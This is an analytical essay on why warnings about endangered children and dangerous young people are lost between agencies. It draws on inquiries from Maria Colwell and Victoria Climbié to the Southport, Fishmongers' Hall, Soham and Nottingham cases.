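Sometimes the sender of a warning believes someone will act on it when nobody will. The Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), a British charity, describes how this happens in *Confusion about ‘referrals’ and ‘contacts’ in children’s social care (CSC)*. Its researchers analysed 38 serious case reviews, and practitioners discussed the findings at three meetings. In several cases, professionals thought they had made a referral and that social workers would assess the child, but the council had recorded the message as a "contact", meaning information to keep on file, and did nothing more.

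Practitioners at the meetings said that councils had introduced the distinction to cope with very high demand. One nurse described a police policy of referring every domestic violence incident, which made it hard to tell which families were in most danger. Another participant said that agencies felt they should tell the council everything because it had the wider picture. These problems come from a low threshold for passing on information, and sorting messages into two categories is a sensible response.

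Problems arose when the council did not tell the sender which category it had chosen. Council staff assumed other agencies knew how the system worked, but some senders had no training in making referrals, and some had little experience of child protection. Call centres could also make it harder to speak to another professional.

A teacher who wrongly believes a social worker is visiting will probably wait, whereas one who knows the council has taken no action can ring again, add what she left out or ask a manager to challenge the decision. The mistaken belief can therefore do more harm than an open refusal. The participants asked for training, advice on referrals, more consistent language and a system for giving feedback. To solve the problem, even a prompt acknowledgement would have to tell the sender whether anyone was going to assess the child, not just that the message had arrived.

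SCIE does not estimate how often the confusion occurs. All 38 reviews concerned cases with terrible outcomes, so they can't show how many contacts councils filed correctly and without harm.

Feinstein and colleagues report similar problems with feedback elsewhere. School staff described replies from social care as slow or non-existent, and some felt powerless when the council rejected a referral without valuing their judgement. A dental service in Sheffield tested a standard procedure for children who missed appointments. During the evaluation, 91 children missed appointments, and staff shared information about 25 of them with other professionals, usually by writing to the family doctor. Six professionals replied. Some dental staff wondered whether anyone valued the information they sent.

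When agencies don't talk to each other, each side also has to guess at the other's motives. Many schools ring social care on Friday afternoons because, teachers explain, children who dread the weekend at home often speak up just before it begins. Social workers may think the school has withheld the information all week. A short conversation could clear up the misunderstanding, but social workers would probably take a time-stamped form as confirmation of their suspicion.

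Recipients may also treat a message as more certain than the sender intended. Feinstein and colleagues cite examples from the same 38 reviews in which police and social workers treated a doctor's explanation of an injury as definitive, although the doctor had offered it as one of several possibilities. Sometimes related facts are kept in separate records. A baby's health record may name only the mother, so a midwife reading it has no link to the father's medical history.

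### Is data protection law the obstacle?

Professionals often cite the law as a reason for not sharing information. In one study that Feinstein and colleagues describe, some staff were overcautious because they misunderstood the legislation and feared liability. In a 2021 review of babies injured by male carers, the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel reported that data protection rules had made sharing less effective and more complex. Staff believed they could not share information until a case met the threshold for a section 47 enquiry, but they could not tell whether it did without sharing information. The Panel also found that one council had withheld information from a joint screening team because a father refused consent, even though the child was already the subject of care proceedings.

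The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to share sensitive information without consent when this is necessary to protect a child from neglect or harm and there is a reason for not getting consent, such as that asking would undermine the protection. The provision does not require them to wait for a section 47 enquiry. Staff who think it does are confusing the threshold for investigating a family with the one for sharing information with a colleague.

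Misreading the law can't be the whole explanation either. Agencies failed to combine what they knew about Maria Colwell, whose stepfather killed her in 1973, eleven years before Britain's first Data Protection Act. Lees saw information disappear between teams in one department, where it didn't need to be shared with another organisation. In the cases SCIE describes, the sender had passed the information on. The students in the hidden-profile experiments had no data protection rules to follow. Better legal guidance might persuade a worried receptionist to share information, but it would not help with these other failures.

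Some of the caution is justified. The law requires sharing to be necessary and proportionate, and a single weak sign may leave doubt about both. Feinstein and colleagues argue that privacy and sharing both have a sound legal and ethical basis, so they object to treating privacy as merely a misunderstanding. In a small study they describe, professionals regarded confidentiality as essential to young people's trust in them. Researchers in another study asked parents about linking official records to identify families who might need help. Parents in better-paid, higher-status jobs were more willing to accept this, while Black, lone and younger parents were less willing and less trusting. If parents who distrust the system tell a health visitor less, wider sharing could reduce the number of warnings agencies receive.

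## What inquiries into children's deaths found

An inquiry can follow one child through the files of every agency involved and question the staff who wrote them, which neither an experiment nor a researcher in a single office can do. But inquiry teams know from the start that the child died, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. A note about a bruise looks far more alarming to a reader who knows the child later died. British inquiries have blamed poor communication since the 1970s, though what they mean by it has changed a good deal.

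### Maria Colwell

Maria Colwell spent most of her childhood with an aunt and uncle who fostered her. When she was six, her mother wanted her back and East Sussex County Council did not oppose this, although a social worker continued to supervise her. Fifteen months later, in January 1973, her stepfather beat her to death in Brighton. The University of Edinburgh's *Maria Colwell dies* reports 50 official visits to the family, by officials including social workers, health visitors, police and housing officers.

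After a public outcry, the government appointed the barrister T. G. Field-Fisher to chair an inquiry. His committee reported in 1974 that the system had failed, mainly because the agencies communicated and coordinated badly. The Spectator (1974) complained that people always blame "The System" in such cases. The complaint is partly fair, because staff can all agree that communication was poor without any of them answering for a decision.

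Poor communication between agencies only partly explains the failure to protect Maria. A barrister told the inquiry that people had made thirty complaints of ill-treatment before she died, according to a Times headline of October 1973 listed in *Killing of Maria Colwell*. The figure comes from a hearing and not from the committee's findings, but it means that neighbours and others had noticed the danger and reported it many times. Besides not putting the complaints together, the agencies failed to act on the ones they had.

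The committee wanted agencies to coordinate their work more closely. In response to the case, Parliament also provided for separate representation of the child, so that someone would speak for the child in court when the council and the parent agreed with each other. The children's guardian now does this job, and the role comes up again in the case of Sara Sharif.

### Victoria Climbié

Victoria Climbié died in London on 25 February 2000, aged eight, after 11 months in England. Her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, had brought her there for a better life. Kouao and her boyfriend, Carl Manning, tortured Victoria for months, and the pathologist found 128 separate injuries on her body.

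*The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) lists the organisations that had known Victoria Climbié. The first was a council office for homeless people in Ealing, in April 1999. It was followed by two more housing authorities, four social services departments, two police child protection teams, a centre run by the children's charity NSPCC, and two hospitals. The inquiry's lawyer counted 12 occasions when one of them could have stepped in, and the hearings revealed several more. Stepping in would never have taken great skill or much time, and sometimes a manager needed only to ask a sensible question or open the file.

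By Laming's account, both hospitals admitted Victoria because staff suspected that somebody was deliberately hurting her, and social workers and child protection officers dealt with her case afterwards. These services had the most important fact about her, but they misread it or stopped pursuing it. This makes it hard to take literally Laming's statement that they knew "little or nothing more about Victoria" at the end than at the start.

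The misreading began at the Central Middlesex Hospital in July 1999, when the consultant, Ruby Schwartz, decided that scabies had caused the marks on Victoria's skin. Social workers and police took this to mean nobody had abused her, and she went home with Kouao the next day. A locum junior doctor who knew little about local child protection procedures handled the discharge alone. Within weeks Victoria was in the North Middlesex Hospital, where social workers again drew a more reassuring conclusion than the consultant, Mary Rossiter, had intended. Schwartz told the inquiry she could not explain how others had interpreted her words. Rossiter said she had grasped "the depth of misunderstanding" only after reading one letter several times.

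The warning had therefore passed the first four of the six steps but failed at the fifth, when the recipient has to understand it. Under Laming's remedy, the sender must make sure that the information is clear, and the recipient must query anything uncertain. The recipient's duty was a new emphasis, because most procedures had covered what to send but few had covered ringing back with questions.

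The sixth step also failed. In Victoria's last weeks, a social worker went to the flat several times, got no answer and assumed that the family had moved, though Victoria may have been lying tied up in the bath a few yards away. Haringey council closed her case on the day she died.

Laming blamed managers more than front-line staff. As the University of Huddersfield's *Background to the Victoria Climbié Inquiry* points out, no earlier inquiry had done this. In 1998/99, Brent council spent £14.5 million on services for children and families, although the government's formula allowed for £28 million. Haringey's staff had 13 separate policy and guidance documents on children's services, and Ealing's manual did not mention the Children Act 1989, which was by then about ten years old. Outside office hours, which is most of the week, one person with perhaps no experience of children's work often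 covered a whole borough. Several senior people told Laming that nobody had informed them of the problems, and he replied that finding out was their job.

Lord Laming's 108 recommendations deal largely with who is responsible for managing the risk to children. He wanted an unbroken line of accountability from a board of ministers down to a named director in each area, and he asked the government to study whether a national database of all children was feasible. He rejected a national child protection agency, partly because putting staff from different services into a dedicated team might make their separate responsibilities less clear.

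Laming also heard that data protection and human rights law inhibited information sharing, because staff who shared a concern risked breaking the law unless they thought the child needed protection. He saw that this could lead some staff to keep quiet and others to exaggerate their concerns to meet the threshold, which would leave recipients unsure how seriously to take later concerns.

One contributor to the inquiry's seminars described the frustration of reading the long chronology in a case review. The pattern is obvious on the page, but at the time the family doctor, the hospital and the police each had only a piece of it. However, a chronology takes months to compile after a death, and nobody had one while the child was alive. Laming accepts that hindsight distorts many judgements of this kind, but argues that Victoria's case was different because she was in plain view. His strongest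 examples do not depend on hindsight, because a suspicious hospital admission is a reason to check however the case turns out.

Reder and Duncan (2004) argue in *Making the Most of the Victoria Climbie Inquiry Report* that earlier inquiries had already called for much the same improvements in training, practice and resources, and that governments and agencies had not adequately responded. If so, the inadequate response to those inquiries was part of the problem.

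### Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson

Twenty years after Victoria's death, social workers and police received direct warnings about two children and visited both. Arthur Labinjo-Hughes was six when his father's partner killed him in Solihull in June 2020. Star Hobson was 16 months old when her mother's partner killed her near Bradford that September. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel examined both cases in *Child Protection in England*, its national review of May 2022.

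On 16 April 2020, Arthur's grandmother told Solihull council that she had seen bruises on his back. Two council workers visited the next day, saw one faint bruise, accepted that he had got it in a play-fight with another child, and recorded no safeguarding concern. An uncle sent photographs of the bruises to the police. The agencies never held a strategy discussion, where they could have compared the photographs with what the visitors had seen. Professionals had come to regard the father, whom a jury later convicted of manslaughter, as the parent who protected Arthur.

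Bradford council received five referrals about Star between January and September 2020, most from relatives and friends of the family. Her mother and her mother's partner said the relatives disliked their same-sex relationship, and social workers came to believe the referrals were malicious. The last one, on 2 September, came from a great-grandfather who had a video of bruising on Star's face. The council closed the case on 15 September, and Star died a week later. The council's children's services were in turmoil at the time, with heavy workloads and inexperienced staff.

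In both cases someone had recorded the injuries on camera and sent the warning to the right place. The Panel criticised how agencies shared and sought information, but it gave at least as much weight to poor critical thinking. Staff formed an early view of the family and did not test it, and nobody from another agency challenged them. The formal procedures that might have forced a challenge never started, because somebody had to take the concern seriously first.

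The Panel's main recommendation was for a joint child protection unit in every area, in which experienced social workers, police officers and health staff would work together on the most serious cases. Laming had warned against a similar dedicated team because he had seen agencies neglecting their own basic duties and wanted each to do its job properly. The Panel was responding to a different problem, that agencies were making judgements alone, and wanted specialists from other professions to question them.

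### Sara Sharif

Sara Sharif was ten when her father, Urfan Sharif, and her stepmother, Beinash Batool, murdered her in Surrey in August 2023. The local safeguarding partnership had independent authors review the case (Surrey County Council, 2025) and published their findings in November 2025.

Social workers had first tried to protect Sara ten years earlier, when she was a few months old. They wanted a family court to remove her from her parents, but the plan changed after the first hearings. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Where children's guardian and social workers have opposing views* (2025), the social workers felt that the views of the children's guardian "took precedence" over their own. The guardian is the expert whom the court appoints to represent the child's interests. Everyone in the courtroom could hear the concern about Sara, so more information sharing would not have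 helped. The reviewers recommended that when the guardian and the council disagree, the judge should receive a short summary of their differences.

The reviewers were harshest about how professionals treated the long history of domestic abuse by Sara Sharif's father. Woking News & Mail's *Safeguarding report exposes catalogue of failings before Sara Sharif's murder* quotes them as writing that almost all the professionals involved overlooked, underestimated or failed to act on its seriousness. Those who underestimated the history must have known something about it. Each new worker seems to have weighed the latest incident by itself, although the danger lay in the pattern over ten years.

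In March 2023 Sara Sharif's school reported bruising on her face to the council. Staff made some checks and closed the referral within a week. The following month her father took her out of school to home-educate her. She had also become quieter and her manner had changed, and the reviewers found that nobody had recognised what she was expressing through this change (Dalton, 2025, *Sara Sharif Inquiry Highlights Flaws In Safeguarding Over Many Years*). On 7 August council staff tried to visit her at home but went to the wrong address, and they did not plan another visit until September (Eichler, 2025, *Council staff visited wrong house before Sara Sharif's murder*). Police found her body on 10 August.

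The school's warning reached the council, but the recipient gathered too little information to understand it. The mistaken visit was a different and much more ordinary kind of failure, which happened at the last step.

In its *VCF Response to Child Safeguarding Practice Review for Sara Sharif* (2025), the Victoria Climbié Foundation objects to officials' talk of "hidden" children after such cases. The charity argues that Sara was not hidden, because social services had known her throughout her life, and that the state should use its existing powers before taking new ones. This seems right for most of her life, but less convincing for her last four months, when no teacher saw her and the council no longer had an open referral. A check on children who leave school soon after a referral would have addressed that gap, but it would have come after several better chances to protect her.

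### Malachi Subecz

Features of English child protection might by themselves explain these failures. Laming complained that agencies' boundaries no longer matched. In 2003 England had 150 councils with social services departments, 30 health authorities and more than 300 local health trusts. New Zealand has a single national ministry for child protection, Oranga Tamariki. If mismatched boundaries were the main cause, New Zealand should have fewer such failures.

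Malachi Subecz was five when he died on 12 November 2021. His mother had gone to prison to await sentence and left him with a friend from work, Michaela Barriball, who abused and then murdered him. He was in her care for a little over four months. Six public agencies asked Karen Poutasi, a former head of New Zealand's health ministry, to examine how they had dealt with him. *Ensuring strong and effective safety nets to prevent abuse of children* (Poutasi, 2022) describes the following contacts.

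| Who | What they knew | What they did | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin | Had a Facebook photograph that seemed to show bruises on his face | Reported it to Oranga Tamariki the day after he moved in | The ministry closed the report without a full investigation |
| A probation officer | Feared that someone could use Malachi to influence his mother's court case | Told Oranga Tamariki, then a prison intelligence team | The team thought the officer should tell the police, but never said so to the officer |
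| Childcare staff | Saw injuries, and heard Malachi deny that he had fallen off his bike | Took photographs | They did not send a report, although their own policy required one |
| Guests at a family function | Saw a burn on his forehead | Asked Barriball, who said a doctor had seen it | They accepted the answer |
| A medical centre | Barriball wanted him assessed for autism | Saw him on 28 October without a physical examination | Nobody noticed a serious burn on his abdomen |

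A relative also applied to the Family Court for Malachi to live with his family. The court brought the hearing forward, but procedural problems arose, Barriball made herself unavailable, and Malachi died before the judge could hear the case. Barriball had meanwhile texted her partner that she feared she would kill the boy.

Poutasi divides the people around Malachi into those who tried to act but were not listened to, those who were unsure and did nothing, and those who knew and chose to do nothing. Better channels between agencies might have helped the people who were unsure, but would have done little for the cousin, who had found the right channel on the second day.

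Poutasi nevertheless puts information sharing at the centre of the report, repeating a remark that everyone has a piece of the jigsaw and nobody has the full picture. The remark comes from an official report of 2000 on the death of another boy, James Whakaruru, so the diagnosis was already two decades old in New Zealand. It is true of Malachi's case as a whole, but Oranga Tamariki already had information from both the cousin and the probation officer. The ministry could have asked other agencies for more by opening an investigation, and the law allowed them to answer. Its chief social worker later called the decision to close the cousin's report a significant practice mistake.

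Some of Poutasi's recommendations concern the recipients of information. When a court jails a sole parent, Oranga Tamariki should help choose the child's carer. Health agencies should join the protocol that Oranga Tamariki and the police use for suspected abuse, and doctors should be able to see a child's records from other clinics and hospitals. Regulators should check that nurseries both have and follow child protection policies. The government accepted all 14 recommendations in October 2025, almost three years after the report, according to Oranga Tamariki's *Reviews in relation to Malachi Subecz and whānau and our response*.

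Poutasi also wanted the law to require certain professionals to report suspected abuse. Keddell (2022) opposes this in *Mandatory reporting*, calling it "a policy without reason". In this case, a legal duty might have made the childcare staff send their photographs, which their own policy had not made them do. But the cousin and the probation officer reported without a legal duty, and the childcare centre's report would also have gone to the ministry that had already closed the cousin's report.

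Malachi's case shows that the same pattern can appear under a single national ministry. The mismatched boundaries Laming described may make such failures more likely, but the failures can happen without them. One case cannot show how often warnings fail in New Zealand, and the country's social workers share many habits and ideas with their English colleagues.

### Warnings from relatives

Relatives gave some of the clearest warnings about Arthur, Star and Malachi, but in each case officials trusted the word of an adult responsible for the child instead. The cousin who warned about Malachi was free to check on him and had a photograph, but Oranga Tamariki relied on the assurances of his mother, who was in prison. Poutasi points out that imprisoned parents have very little means of checking how their children are.

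Social workers have reasons to be careful with reports from relatives. Some people make false reports to win a custody dispute or punish a former partner, and a social worker who believed every relative would put many innocent parents through an investigation. Reports from several relatives may also all come from a single sighting.

Even well-founded suspicion of a report may not justify closing the case. Suppose that three out of four reports from feuding relatives are false. The next one still has a 25 per cent chance of being true, far above the 10 per cent at which the agencies in the earlier example would investigate. With these invented numbers, a recipient would have to assume that more than nine in ten such reports were false before it became reasonable to do nothing.

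Once staff have called a family malicious, further reports can weaken the family's case. A second or third call about the same child ought to raise concern, at least if the caller has seen something new, but someone who already believes in a family feud sees it as more of the feud. Each new report from Star's relatives may have made staff in Bradford less likely to believe them.

A relative's motive matters less when the warning includes evidence that an outsider can check. Arthur's family sent photographs, Star's sent a video, and Malachi's cousin sent a picture from Facebook. Images can be old or badly lit, and a bruise does not show who caused it, but a paediatrician could have examined each child and compared the injuries with the images.

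## What inquiries into violent attacks found

Several agencies had known the boy who committed the Southport murders for almost five years. The public inquiry attributes the failure to stop him more to uncertainty about who was responsible than to lost information. English law makes the local council responsible for investigating when a child may be in danger at home, but it is much less clear who should investigate when a child may hurt somebody.

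On 29 July 2024 the boy, then 17, took a kitchen knife into a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and murdered three girls aged six to nine: Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar. He injured ten other people, eight of them children. The government appointed Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, to find out how the attack had happened. The Southport Inquiry (2026) published its Phase 1 report on 13 April 2026. To spare the survivors, it calls the attacker only AR.

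### A danger that no agency owned

Lawyers for the Southport Inquiry asked witnesses which agency had been responsible for the danger AR posed to other people, and got no consistent answer. Only the council's youth justice service accepted any responsibility, and that was for assessing the danger while a court order was in force, from February 2020 to January 2021. Fulford calls the failure to take ownership of the risk his most important conclusion. He writes that concerns had no "destination", because nobody had the job of making sure that someone assessed the danger quickly and dealt with it.

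The danger was plain by the end of 2019, when AR was 13. Range High School had excluded him that October for carrying a knife. On 11 December he went back with a kitchen knife and a hockey stick he had modified as a weapon, looking for a boy he believed had bullied him. When staff chased him, he attacked another pupil with the stick. He told the health worker who assessed him in custody that he had wanted to kill the boy he was looking for.

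Six days after the attack, the council's social care department brought together two police forces, Prevent officers, the children's mental health service and both of AR's schools. They found no evidence that AR or his brother was at risk of significant harm, a test that covers harm to the child but not harm the child may do. A meeting on 6 January 2020 reached much the same view. At another, on 21 January, someone suggested that the Acorns School, which had taken AR after his exclusion, was "holding the baby!" Participants discussed who should assess the risk but named no lead agency.

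The forensic mental health service, which specialises in young people who may be dangerous, missed the meetings on 17 December and 6 January, and the ordinary children's mental health service missed those on 21 January and 4 March. The forensic service closed the case in March without a structured assessment of the danger to others. But most of the agencies had the central facts in December 2019 and had discussed them in the same meeting, so a lack of sharing does not explain why none of them took charge.

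Three multi-agency frameworks could have dealt with AR at the time.

| Framework | What it exists to prevent | What happened to AR's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent, through Channel panels | People being drawn into terrorism | Officers closed all three referrals without sending any to a panel |
| Child protection | Harm to the child | Social workers saw no significant harm to AR and passed the case to early help |
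| Early help, through "Team Around the Family" meetings | Family problems growing until a child needs protection | Support workers tried to help with anxiety and family relationships, and repeatedly closed the case |

AR was violent but had no clear ideology, and he posed a greater risk to others than he faced himself. Family support could do little about a boy who wanted to kill someone. His convictions in February 2020 made him eligible in theory for MAPPA, the system for managing offenders in the community, but Fulford thought it very unlikely that anyone would have referred a child his age.

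Fulford thought Prevent was the most likely of the three frameworks to have worked. He found that, given what officers ought to have known, they should have sent AR to a Channel panel after each of his three referrals. The same officer assessed all three, and so could have considered the earlier ones without a colleague passing them on. Counter Terrorism Policing says the decisions followed the policy of the time, in a system built for different dangers. That may be true, but the officers could still be at fault for asking too little. The regional counter-terrorism unit, CTPNW (2025), accepts that they should have sought specialist advice, which might have helped them better understand AR's mental health.

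The entry rules also affect how people describe a concern. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* argues that it is easier to get a child into Prevent than into the safeguarding system, although Prevent ought to come much later. If so, a school with a frightening pupil has a reason to present him as a possible terrorist. A Prevent officer who finds no ideology may then close the case, however frightening the pupil is.

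### How the warning faded

The Southport Inquiry found that agencies lost or diluted information over the years, sometimes within a single organisation. No agency was in charge of dealing with the danger, so none had the job of keeping the evidence together.

Information was first lost in October 2019, after AR told Childline, a telephone helpline for children, that he wanted to kill another pupil and had taken a knife to school. Childline alerted the National Crime Agency, which alerted Lancashire police, and two officers visited him that night. He admitted carrying the knife about ten times and said he would have used it if things with the other boy had reached a certain point. The police told the school about the knife and sent the council a high-risk referral. But according to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, they did not tell the school or the council's safeguarding hub what he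 had said about using it. AR told the school himself the next morning, but the council did not properly learn of it until after the hockey stick attack.

A boy who carries a knife because he is frightened needs a different response from one who intends to stab somebody. AR's father kept insisting that his son carried a knife out of fear. A youth justice worker assessed AR in March 2020, apparently without knowing that he had twice said he intended to use the knife, and rated the risk as medium. Later ratings were lower.

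| Date | Who made the assessment | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Youth justice service | Medium |
| December 2020 | Youth justice service | Low |
| March 2022 | Children's mental health service | No current risk identified |
| February 2024 | Children's mental health service | None |

During those years AR bought three machetes and castor beans, from which he made crude ricin, a poison. Fulford found nothing to suggest that the danger had ever fallen. AR refused to see most of the people who might have assessed him, so they had little new evidence, and they seem to have treated the lack of evidence as a sign that he was safe.

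Prevent never received AR's browsing history. The Acorns School had a record of it for a single day, 15 November 2019, when he read about a school shooting and searched repeatedly for pictures of gruesome injuries. The school mentioned violent searches in its first Prevent referral but did not send the record, and the officers did not press for it. AR told them the school had taken his searches out of context. He also claimed that he looked only at what other pupils did, or at links they had sent him, which the record would have shown to be a lie. CTPNW accepts that it should have taken further steps to get the record.

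When AR changed schools in March 2022, the Acorns School sent Presfield High School a full child protection report on him. Nobody at Presfield opened it until after the murders, 28 months later. In May 2022, with the report unopened in its own system, Presfield asked the council about AR's past contact with social services. The council refused to answer without a parent's consent or an immediate safeguarding risk.

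Lancashire police repeatedly acted as if their job was done once they had sent a referral to the safeguarding hub, even when officers had to keep returning to the same house. The Southport Inquiry found that neither the hub nor the other agencies routinely told the police what happened after a referral. Without that feedback, the police could assume that someone else was dealing with the problem, as could those whose referrals councils had filed as "contacts".

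### The knife on the bus

On 17 March 2022, three days after the council's early help team had closed his case, AR was due to visit his new school. Instead he went missing with a kitchen knife, and police found him on a bus. He was 15. He told the officers he had wanted to stab someone to get his social media accounts deleted, and he mentioned making poison. The officers, two probationary constables, knew very little about his past. They took him home, and the police soon closed the criminal investigation, explaining his behaviour as a mental health episode.

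Fulford concluded that officers with even a remotely adequate picture of AR's history would have arrested him. They would probably then have searched his home and found the castor beans he had bought two months earlier and an Al-Qaeda training manual on his computer. *Statement from Chief Constable Sacha Hatchett, Lancashire Constabulary* accepts that the force had an opportunity to arrest him and did not adequately assess the risk he posed to others.

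Details of the incident got lost as people passed them on. One of the constables sent the safeguarding hub a high-risk referral the next day, but staff there could not reach AR's mother and closed the case within days. A council worker who interviewed AR about going missing had few details, and AR suggested that he had not had a weapon. He also did not mention the knife to his mental health case manager. When The Acorns School asked the mental health service about the incident to update its risk assessment, the reply did not mention the knife either. A psychiatrist who saw him in April knew about the knife but not about the poison or his wish to stab someone.

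Fulford's conclusion about the arrest is persuasive, though the missing history may matter less than he suggests. AR had a knife in a public place and had just told two police officers that he wanted to stab somebody. That was the most important evidence, and it was reason to arrest him even if he had never been in trouble before. Knowing his history would, however, have made it harder for the officers to attribute all his behaviour to illness.

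### The people who knew most

AR's parents knew more than any agency, and the Southport Inquiry found that they often withheld what they knew. In November 2020 his father refused to let a family support worker share her assessment with the youth justice service, which he said was in charge of punishing his son. Her service depended on parents' consent, so she agreed not to. The consent rule is meant to protect families, but here it gave control of the information to someone with a strong reason to hide it.

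A week before the murders, AR got into a taxi he had booked to Range High School, carrying a rucksack that his father believed held a knife. His father begged the driver not to take him. The parents then cleaned AR's room and saw some of the weapons he had collected. AR warned his father that there would be consequences if he interfered again. A few days later the father told AR's older brother that AR was dangerous and could kill him. On the morning of the attack the parents knew that AR had gone out, and his mother had found empty packaging for a knife, but they didn't call the police.

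Fulford concluded that AR's parents kept quiet because they feared losing him to care or custody. He was sure the attack would not have happened if they had reported what they knew. He also found it "highly likely" that proper arrangements by the agencies from December 2019 would have prevented the murders.

The parents had asked for help before, calling 999 twice in November 2021 and again in May 2022. The father also reported AR missing on the day of the bus incident. Each call led to a referral, but the referrals brought the family little lasting help. By July 2024 the parents had far more serious information and much more to lose by sharing it. Better procedures for sharing information between agencies do not change the choice facing a parent in that position, who is asked to report a child to agencies that may take him away and has no good reason to think they will otherwise do much.

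### One body and one assessment

In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), published in July, the government agrees with all 67 of the Inquiry's recommendations. But the recommendation on Fulford's main conclusion is only for Phase 2 of the Inquiry to consider which single body should record, monitor and coordinate work with young people who present a high risk of serious harm. That body could be an existing agency, a new one, or a structure like MAPPA.

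Fulford also wants Phase 2 to consider a risk assessment that all the services would share. The agencies had no common form that set out even AR's basic history, and each assessed him by its own method. One psychiatrist proposed a system that would let every agency see the others' information. Fulford thought this was probably unachievable, for reasons of principle and practice. He thought a shared assessment under one responsible body would achieve the same result more proportionately.

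A single body would need its own threshold for taking cases. If the threshold is low, other agencies may refer every teenager who worries them and consider their own work done, which is the habit Fulford wants to end. A high threshold would exclude some dangerous people, possibly including AR after December 2020, when his official rating was low. The new body could have helped only by taking his case in 2019 and keeping it while other agencies lost interest.

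An inquiry into one attacker also cannot show how many other teenagers have carried knives and talked about killing but never killed anyone. Without that number, it is hard to judge how many people the body would have to watch, or how often it would be wrong.

Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry formally began on 8 July 2026, according to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026). It concerns people at risk of committing extreme violence not mainly driven by ideology, whom the Inquiry's *Approach to the Phase 2 Terms of Reference* (2026) calls "violence fixated individuals". Sky News' *Southport inquiry chair says young people 'must be diverted from impulses'* (2026) reports that the Inquiry is using six case studies. These may show whether other cases followed the same pattern, though they too will provide little evidence about people who seemed dangerous but committed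 no violence.

The Southport Inquiry began two weeks of seminar-style hearings on 8 September (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). In October it heard that councils need guidance on people prone to violence, so that staff do not have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). So two years after the murders, staff still had to sort people by motive before they knew where to send a concern. The Inquiry was still hearing evidence in November, when a manager from the social network X appeared before it (Brahde, 2026, *Violent video watched by Southport killer still on X*).

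The Phase 2 report is due in spring 2027. A Home Office taskforce is studying how agencies decide who is responsible for a risk, especially when a case moves between them. Nobody has yet chosen the single body.

### Fishmongers' Hall: regular meetings under MAPPA

If Phase 2 recommends something like MAPPA, it will have to address the case of Usman Khan. Khan was released in December 2018 after eight years in prison for a terrorism offence, and police and probation staff in Staffordshire then managed him under MAPPA. On 29 November 2019 he travelled to London, alone and with official permission, for an event at Fishmongers' Hall run by Learning Together, a University of Cambridge programme that brought students and prisoners together. There he killed Jack Merritt, who worked for the programme, and Saskia Jones, a volunteer.

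Khan's case had nearly all the safeguards that AR's lacked. Because he had a serious conviction, he clearly qualified for a legal framework that required the agencies to cooperate. A probation officer supervised him, and the agencies met regularly to discuss him and could control where he went.

The inquest jury nevertheless found in May 2021 that the agencies had managed Khan unacceptably and that accountability was lacking. It criticised how they shared information and guidance, and found that people with relevant expertise had missed opportunities to advise. No one had completed a risk assessment for the London event. The jury also found a blind spot about the danger he posed, which it linked to his image as a "poster boy" for the programme.

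The inquests heard that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had received intelligence around the time of Khan's release that he might carry out an attack. His probation officer did not know about it, and could have attended every meeting without any chance of hearing it. In a hidden-profile experiment, by contrast, at least one person at the table knows the crucial fact and could mention it.

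But secrecy doesn't explain the missing risk assessment, because everyone who managed Khan knew what he had been convicted of, and the trip wasn't hidden. Regular meetings can make such an omission more likely, because each agency may assume that another would have objected if the plan were dangerous. Someone has to be responsible for asking what could go wrong with a particular decision and have the authority to stop it.

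This attack shows that a named supervisor, a legal duty to cooperate and frequent meetings do not always prevent an attack, though one case cannot show how well MAPPA works for the tens of thousands of offenders it covers. In the Southport case, agencies also met repeatedly in the winter of 2019–20, and then moved the case to a less intensive service.

### Soham: a pattern that police failed to keep

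An agency can share only the information it has on record. Ian Huntley, a school caretaker, murdered two ten-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman, in Soham, Cambridgeshire, in August 2002. The Bichard Inquiry, which reported in June 2004, examined how he had passed a police check for the job despite his history in another part of England.

Between 1995 and 1999, Humberside Police learned of allegations that Huntley had committed eight sexual offences. None led to a conviction. Officers mostly dealt with each allegation by itself, and social workers did the same with several reports that he was having sex with under-age girls. In 1999 one officer saw the pattern and described Huntley in an intelligence report as a serial sex attacker, but the force later deleted the report.

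Cambridgeshire Constabulary, which carried out the check in late 2001, made a separate mistake by searching the national police computer only under Nixon, another surname Huntley used. But even if Cambridgeshire had made a perfect request, Humberside might have had little to send, because it had failed to keep its most useful piece of evidence. The failure occurred at the second of the six steps, recording, and a faster link between the two forces could not have fixed it.

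Humberside's chief constable at first blamed data protection law for the deletion of records. Sir Michael Bichard, who led the inquiry, did not accept that the law was the problem, and asked for clearer guidance on what police should keep, delete and share. He also recommended a national police intelligence system so that one force could find information held by another.

It is uncertain whether a better check would have saved the girls. Huntley did not work at their school, and they knew him through his girlfriend, who had been a classroom assistant there. But his house in Soham came with his job, so he might not have lived there if a check had stopped him from being hired.

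### Nottingham: records that nobody opened

On 13 June 2023 Valdo Calocane, who had paranoid schizophrenia, killed three people and seriously injured three others in Nottingham. According to the Nottingham Inquiry's website, he had received mental health treatment during the previous three years. He had also had contact with the police. The inquiry heard closing submissions on 8 and 9 September 2026 (Serjeants' Inn Chambers, *Nottingham Inquiry*, 2026) and is due to report by April 2027 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Nottingham Inquiry opening hearings*, 2026). Until then there is evidence from witnesses and lawyers but no findings, so any lesson from the case is provisional.

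Some of the evidence concerns a complete and available record that an officer did not check. A few weeks before the killings, two Leicestershire officers went to an incident involving Calocane at a warehouse. Their lawyer told the inquiry that one of them did not look at the records of Calocane's earlier encounters with police, which would have led her to an outstanding warrant for his arrest. Sky News' *Police failed to arrest Nottingham triple killer on warrant months before attacks* (2026) reports that the officers accepted their shortcomings and that their chief constable apologised. Unlike in Soham, the police had recorded the relevant information, and the officer could have read it without another agency's permission, much as staff at Presfield needed only to open AR's report.

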